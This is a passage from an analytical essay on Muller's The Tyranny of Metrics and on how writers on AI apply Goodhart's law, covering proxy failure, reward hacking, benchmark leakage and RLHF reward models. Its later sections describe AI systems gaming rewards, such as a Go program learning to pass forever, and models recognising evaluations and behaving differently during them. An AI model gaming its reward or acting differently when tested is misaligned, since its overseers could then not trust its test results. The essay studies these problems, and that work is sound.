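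In his preface to the 2019 paperback, Muller replies that the case chapters are illustrative and "by no means intended to be definitive". This is fair if he claims only that the same failures recur in different fields. But he also writes in the preface that organizations "frequently" use metrics in harmful ways, and a collection of failures can't show how frequent they are without a count of the metrics that worked. Muller reports a steady stream of readers telling him that the situation is even worse than he described, but people who are content with their performance targets have less reason to write to him. Chivers, however, finds the case studies detailed and well reasoned, and the research on surgeons and emergency departments is much more than anecdote.

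The oddest of the new cases in the preface is baseball. Analysts determined that teams score more through home runs than through ordinary hits, so batters now swing for home runs and accept more strikeouts. Fewer players run the bases, and Muller thinks the duller game has driven spectators away. He calls this metric fixation, but nobody gamed the numbers, and using them did help teams score runs. Spectators lost out because no single team was trying to maximize their enjoyment, and better measurement by each team would only make the game less enjoyable for them.

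His example from foreign aid fits his argument better. Congress pressed for measurable results, and American water projects moved from dams, irrigation and conservation policy toward taps and toilets, which officials can easily count. This is goal displacement, although families without toilets might not think the money was misdirected.

### Numbers and accountability

Muller criticizes the idea, common in finance, that skill with probability formulas can substitute for practical knowledge of the underlying assets. Lemieux asks how anyone could value a complex, diversified portfolio without numbers and statistics. Nobody could, but Muller objects only to using them in place of practical knowledge. A bank with a stake in ten thousand mortgages needs both a model to estimate how many borrowers will default and someone to find out whether the lenders checked the borrowers' incomes. Lemieux himself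 accepts that the book is not an attack on quantitative methods.

Lemieux's argument about government is stronger. A barber can tell from his profits whether he is satisfying his customers. National defense has no such test because everyone receives it whether or not they would have paid, so taxpayers need some metric, however imperfect, to judge whether they are getting value. Lemieux thinks Muller tends to overlook this difference, but Muller's main complaint about the New Public Management was that it copied business without having prices. Lemieux concludes from the lack of prices that the public needs metrics more, while Muller concludes that it can trust them less, and both may be right. Lemieux is less persuasive when he blames the tyranny of metrics mainly on government intervention, since Wells Fargo was a private bank that set its own quotas. He nevertheless called the book "short,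 unpretentious, scholarly, and full of insights", and the publisher printed the line in the paperback's front matter.

Chivers agrees that metrics can backfire but says Muller never properly explains how else to judge people's work, and she asks "what other choice do we have?" Muller does suggest listening to parents and letting a charity's beneficiaries judge its results. In SAP's *Stop metrics mania*, an interview for the software company's website, he also proposes bringing back the middle managers whom companies have cut, because they understood how the business actually ran. These are good sources of information about one school or firm, but they have their own biases. Parents, for example, may prefer the teacher who gives high marks. These sources also won't help a health minister find the one hospital in 150 where too many patients are dying.

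Roth adds history that he thinks Muller omits. In the early twentieth century, American government was growing quickly, and nepotism, cronyism and corruption were widespread in public institutions. Reformers turned to metrics partly because officials had used their personal judgment badly. Muller attributes the popularity of metrics to a lack of social trust, and Roth replies that institutions sometimes deserve distrust.

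Collini, by contrast, regards accountability as a cover for one group's control over another, typically managers' control over professionals whose work they don't fully understand. If he is right, better advice about metrics won't do much good, because many managers will value metrics for the control they provide.

### Expert judgment and simple formulas

The most favorable reviewers liked Muller's defense of judgment. Morson, in The American Scholar, links it to Aristotle's view that medicine and navigation can use science but cannot be reduced to it. Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, also draws on Aristotle, for the point that a law is too general to settle every case, no matter how carefully it is written, so a judge has to decide how it applies. Gene Callahan sees metric fixation as a form of rationalism, the attempt to replace experience with technique.

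Psychologists have a well-known reason to doubt this. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules usually did as well or better. Muller mentions such research in his preface, where he writes that behavioral psychologists "delight in demonstrating" people's biases. He then asks who needs judgment based on experience and talent and answers "you do", without rebutting the research.

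Muller's article for Knowledge at Wharton gives a better answer, that "measurement demands judgment". Somebody has to decide what to measure, what the result means, who will see it and whether to attach rewards. Even with a formula that predicts which patients will return to hospital, somebody has to decide whether readmission is the right thing to worry about. This argument supports using judgment to set up a system, but not to decide individual cases, where Meehl found fault with experts' judgment. Meehl's comparisons don't refute Muller's argument about gaming, because they test how well a rule predicts, and a rule that predicts well may stop doing so once people's pay depends on the score.

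The catheter program is awkward for Muller here. Chivers notes that many clinicians at first opposed the checklist as a threat to their autonomy, and that before the program high infection rates were commonly seen as inevitable. The figures helped to show that experienced professionals had misjudged what was possible. Muller can reply that other doctors designed the program, but he would then be putting the profession's best evidence ahead of the judgment of many of its members.

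Muller concedes more in interviews than in the preface. On unSILOed, he said that standardized metrics have a positive role because they counteract prejudice and some other biases. This partly answers Gorcenski's charge that arguing against transparency and accountability means arguing for more biased government. It also suggests that metrics could serve as a check on the experts whose judgment he wants to restore, an idea he could have developed further.

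SAP's interviewer asked Muller about research in which an AI system trained on photographs diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than experienced dermatologists. He called this use of data "genuinely useful" and expected more of it in medicine. He said AI is best at finding measurable variables that even experts have overlooked, or at helping where one person's experience is too limited to develop an intuition. He thought algorithms could not supply vision, ideas or a sense of common purpose, and that a company relying on metrics without human judgment would avoid risk until it failed. His claim about ideas fits the image classifiers he was discussing better than later AI systems. He accepted that a formula can beat an expert at diagnosis, at least where the outcome is clear and the patient has no reason to game the test.

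## How writers on AI have used the book, 2019 to 2026

Writers on AI have mostly worried about harder cases than diagnosing skin cancer. In her 2019 blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, Rachel Thomas argued that most AI methods work by optimizing metrics and so worsen the known dangers of metrics. She and David Uminsky, both then at the University of San Francisco, expanded the post into a preprint in 2020.

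### When the measure is the target

An engineer who trains a neural network first chooses a cost function, a formula that turns the network's mistakes on a set of examples into a single number. Training then repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to make that number smaller. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that deep learning, which trains large networks this way, is by definition "a process in which a measure is the target". Training a network always requires something to optimize, whereas a school board can publish test scores without paying anyone for them.

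A target does harm only if it differs from what people want. Google used the hours people spent watching YouTube as a proxy for how happy they were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says this favored conspiracy theories, because people who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. He explains the incentive well but doesn't measure how many such videos the system promoted.

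At least 22 American states were using essay-grading software that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish scored well if it contained enough sophisticated words. The software also gave students from mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, perhaps because the students had memorized passages to reuse.

The same preprint gives a medical example of a proxy that was poor without any gaming. Researchers looked for the entries in a patient's record that best predicted a future stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. The records listed only strokes that a doctor had diagnosed and billed for, so the model had largely learned to identify people who go to the doctor.

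Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. Neither the post nor the preprint cites Muller, though both cover much of the same material, including Wells Fargo, cheating on school tests and the advice to consult practitioners. The preprint draws on Goodhart, Strathern, and Bevan and Hood instead.

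They also disagree with Muller about using several metrics. He warns that one good metric doesn't justify adding more, while they want a slate of metrics because several are harder to game at once. They advise against reducing the slate to a single score, but training usually needs a single number, so an engineer with several goals has to combine them into a weighted sum, which becomes a new proxy. A slate is therefore more useful for judging a finished system than for training one.

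### Who cites Muller

Few writers on AI cite Muller directly, and those who do use him briefly. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, David Manheim (2023) cites him for the phrase "the tyranny of metrics", which he applies to higher education, and for "metric fixation". Two sentences later, he mentions Thomas and Uminsky as evidence that newer fields have not learned the lesson. He also quotes the last point of Muller's checklist, that metrics can solve few problems, but the reference number he gives is for a 2007 work by Hubbard.

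Manheim is more interested than Muller in designing metrics. His options include keeping a metric secret, choosing it after people have done the work, randomizing the weights, and rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest score. He lists abandoning measurement last. He also tells designers to set a date for reviewing each metric, which is the kind of feedback Gorcenski found missing from Muller's book.

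In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) cite Muller once, in an appendix, for the point that once people optimize an indicator, it can displace an institution's purpose. They are concerned that AI tools that imitate human reviewers would produce more scores without checking more claims, and would make it easier for authors to write papers that look good.

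Other writers make similar arguments without citing Muller. Oliver Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, lists 161 references, none of them to Muller. One is a 1936 article on unintended consequences by Robert Merton, Muller's mentor, so Braganza and Muller both owe something to Merton. Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, trace AI's reliance on scores to the audit culture that Strathern and others criticized. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, use teaching to the test as an example but don't mention Muller. The entry *Goodhart's law* on the forum LessWrong illustrates the danger for AI with a Soviet factory that met its quota by making tiny shoes. Resemblance to Muller is therefore poor evidence of his influence, since any writer could have drawn on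 Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern directly.

### Four kinds of failure

Muller's cases may still be useful to people who build AI systems if proxies fail there in the same ways as in the institutions he describes. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. Muller doesn't use their categories, but his cases fit them, and so do most of the cases Thomas and Uminsky collected.

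| Kind | What goes wrong | In Muller's cases | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly error | The surgeon with the lowest death rate has probably had some luck | So has the model that comes first on a benchmark |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | Some practice for a test may help pupils, but constant drilling crowds out civics | Long viewing suggests satisfaction until conspiracy videos produce it |
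| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Arresting street dealers leaves the drug trade running | Good writers use more long words, but adding long words does not improve an essay |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Hospitals bill returning patients as outpatients | People buy fake clicks to push their videos up the recommendations |

Real cases can belong to more than one row. Wells Fargo's quotas pushed sales beyond what customers wanted, which is extremal, and employees then invented accounts, which is adversarial. The remedies also differ by row. A larger sample reduces the effect of luck on a surgeon's record, and an audit can find false bills, but neither would make arrests of street dealers more useful.

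Muller's most memorable stories are adversarial, meaning that the people in them know they are cheating. The first three kinds of proxy failure don't require a cheat, so they apply more easily to software. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, often looks adversarial but need not be. In one reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the computer player learned to pass forever if the rules allowed it. It need not have wanted to cheat, since training reinforced whatever earned reward.

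### Measure equals goal plus error

A simple model shows how much a high score can mislead. The measure M is the sum of the goal G and an error E, which are independent and each follow a bell curve (normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then goal and half is error. A candidate who scores 4 has an expected goal value of only 2, but one who scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3, so selecting for higher scores still helps.

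The answer changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 come from the same bell curve as before and the other one comes from a curve ten times as wide. A score of 4 now implies an expected goal value of about 1.9, almost the same as before. A score of 6 implies only about 0.3, because most scores that high come from a huge error. Choosing a candidate that scores 6 is therefore worse, on average, than choosing one that scores 4.

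*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a more general result. Goodhart's law is very weak when errors are normally distributed. A power law is a distribution in which enormous values are not especially rare. If the error follows a power law and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Cheating in schools could produce errors of this sort. Most classes' scores are slightly off, but a teacher who alters answer sheets can raise a class's score enormously. A district that gives its prizes to the very highest scorers may give many of them to cheats, and would do better by choosing winners from slightly further down the list.

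The model assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false in Muller's cases. Weak surgeons, for example, have more to gain from refusing sick patients than strong surgeons do. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment without this assumption.

In practice, developers also seldom know what the errors look like. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can translate human preferences perfectly into a formal objective, and that training adds more errors. Without a mathematical description of these errors, developers can't tell harmless ones from ones that become harmful under strong optimization pressure. In the example above, a tester who saw only scores up to 4 would have had little warning of what happens at 6.

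You and colleagues use a similar model for peer review, in which reviewers properly check a share q of papers and rely on a proxy for the rest. In their formula, the correlation between score and true quality is 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r), where r is the variance of the proxy's error divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 1 and reviewers check half the papers, the correlation is 0.89. But this formula fits a conference that averages a checked and an unchecked judgment for every paper. If reviewers instead check half the papers and use the proxy for the others, as the model assumes, (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q and the correlation is 0.82. More checking still raises the correlation, but unchecked papers lower it more than the formula implies.

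### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments can test proxy gaming more cleanly than Muller's cases can, because a researcher who builds a simulated world knows the true goal, while nobody has a true score for a child's education. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers trained programs that learn by trial and error on a proxy reward, increased the optimization pressure, and looked for a sudden drop in the true reward. They compared several ways of measuring the drop on some 4,000 small simulated problems, such as finding a way around a grid. The measures largely agreed, so they kept the simplest, the height of the drop. Because the problems were so simple, the results show how the failure works but not how often it affects commercial systems.

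*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested AI-based metrics that people now use as proxies for the quality of peer reviews. The researchers rewrote reviews while preserving their content, then compared the scores from four families of metrics. A reliable metric should have scored every version about the same, but many gave systematically different scores. In the RottenReviews family, the rewritten reviews scored higher than the original human reviews by 0.383 for comprehensiveness and 5.573 overall, each on its own scale. Metrics tied to identifiable content were more reliable than those that rewarded general polish.

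The result shows an error that training could exploit, though it isn't a case of reward hacking, because nobody was training a system to raise these scores. A developer who used the overall score as a reward would partly reward style, much as the essay-grading software did years earlier. People can exploit such tools as well. In a 2024 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, cited by You and colleagues, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but they could game the assistant with made-up justifications.

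### Fear, pride and intent

Proxies can fail under pressure from a bonus or from a training process. The motives in Muller's cases, such as Wells Fargo employees' fear of losing their jobs, apply less well to a network in training, which has no job to lose. For a network, the nearest equivalent to lowering the stakes is to optimize less, which resembles Manheim's advice to set a standard instead of a value to maximize.

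Professional pride is a bigger difference, because Muller relies on it as a restraint. Braganza's simulation of a competitive society gives him some support. Each simulated person decides how much effort to make, caring about both winning and a shared goal, and the system periodically replaces losers with people who imitate the winners. An earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath did not include concern for the goal, and its scientific methods became steadily less rigorous even though nobody changed them on purpose. In Braganza's version, caring about the goal can hold back the drift toward the proxy, but competition can still trap everyone in practices they know serve the goal badly.

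This is a simulation, so it shows what could happen under his assumptions about human motives. Ordinary training looks more like the earlier model, since it selects whatever scores well and nothing else protects the goal. A teacher may keep teaching civics even if test scores fall somewhat, but a network will do something similar only if its previous training produced that tendency and the new reward doesn't remove it.

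Gasser and colleagues think gaming is a worse problem with AI because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". A hospital manager has to understand a target, find a way around it and persuade the staff to go along, and somebody may refuse. They also argue that people ignore even obvious ways to improve a score, which a model will not do.

This is right about the reward used in training but too strong about benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A benchmark that developers keep out of training can affect a model only through people, who choose the data and decide which version to release. Gasser and colleagues themselves give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several benchmarks had accidentally entered its training data. AI developers have competitors and careers, and leaderboards rank their work, so Muller's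 argument applies to their companies without any analogy between people and software.

Gasser and colleagues report direct evidence that advanced models can recognize when someone is evaluating them, and compare the danger to Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive, whereas a model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Intent matters less to an auditor than to a court, though, because in both cases the test results don't show how the car or model behaves in ordinary use.

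Some remedies should work better on software than on people. Manheim warns that secret metrics and random weights can seem unfair to employees and weaken their trust, but a developer doesn't have to worry that a model will find them unfair. However, he also warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people infer what the evaluators measure. Secrecy also becomes less effective with a model when test questions leak into its training data.

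### Human feedback

Muller's remedy is judgment, and developers use human judgment in training. Hua and Raley explain that human raters rank several answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second system that gives any answer a single score, and then train the main model to produce answers that score highly.

Muller said he wanted "metrics as informing judgment", in a line that strategy+business quotes. Training on human feedback reverses this, because people's judgment informs a metric that then guides the training. The reward model predicts raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for what users need. Thomas and Uminsky mention the danger that raters will prefer an explanation that sounds convincing to one that is accurate.

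Human ratings can still be a good proxy, because reading an answer reveals more about its quality than counting minutes of viewing does. In experiments reported in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), better reward models improved the results of existing training methods, though the paper warns that optimizing an imperfect reward model too hard may make the main model worse. Developers commonly limit the optimization by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This may not be enough if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, according to earlier research cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

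Hua and Raley object that such a system performs "the office of judgment with no capacity for judging". They say a writer could argue with an editor or an examiner, but not with a reward model. This is true of a single answer during training, but developers can collect new rankings, rewrite the raters' instructions or replace the reward model. Each of these steps requires somebody to judge whether the old scores rewarded the right things, and human feedback restores Muller's kind of judgment only to the extent that people keep making that assessment.

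Human review is less necessary where a computer can check the answer. Hua and Raley accept that optimization suits tasks such as finding new mathematical algorithms, because the target is verifiable. The measure in such tasks is close to the goal, as tons of pig iron were for Taylor's factory owners. A computer can't check advice to a patient or comments on an essay in the same way, so somebody still has to read a sample of the answers that the reward model scored highly.
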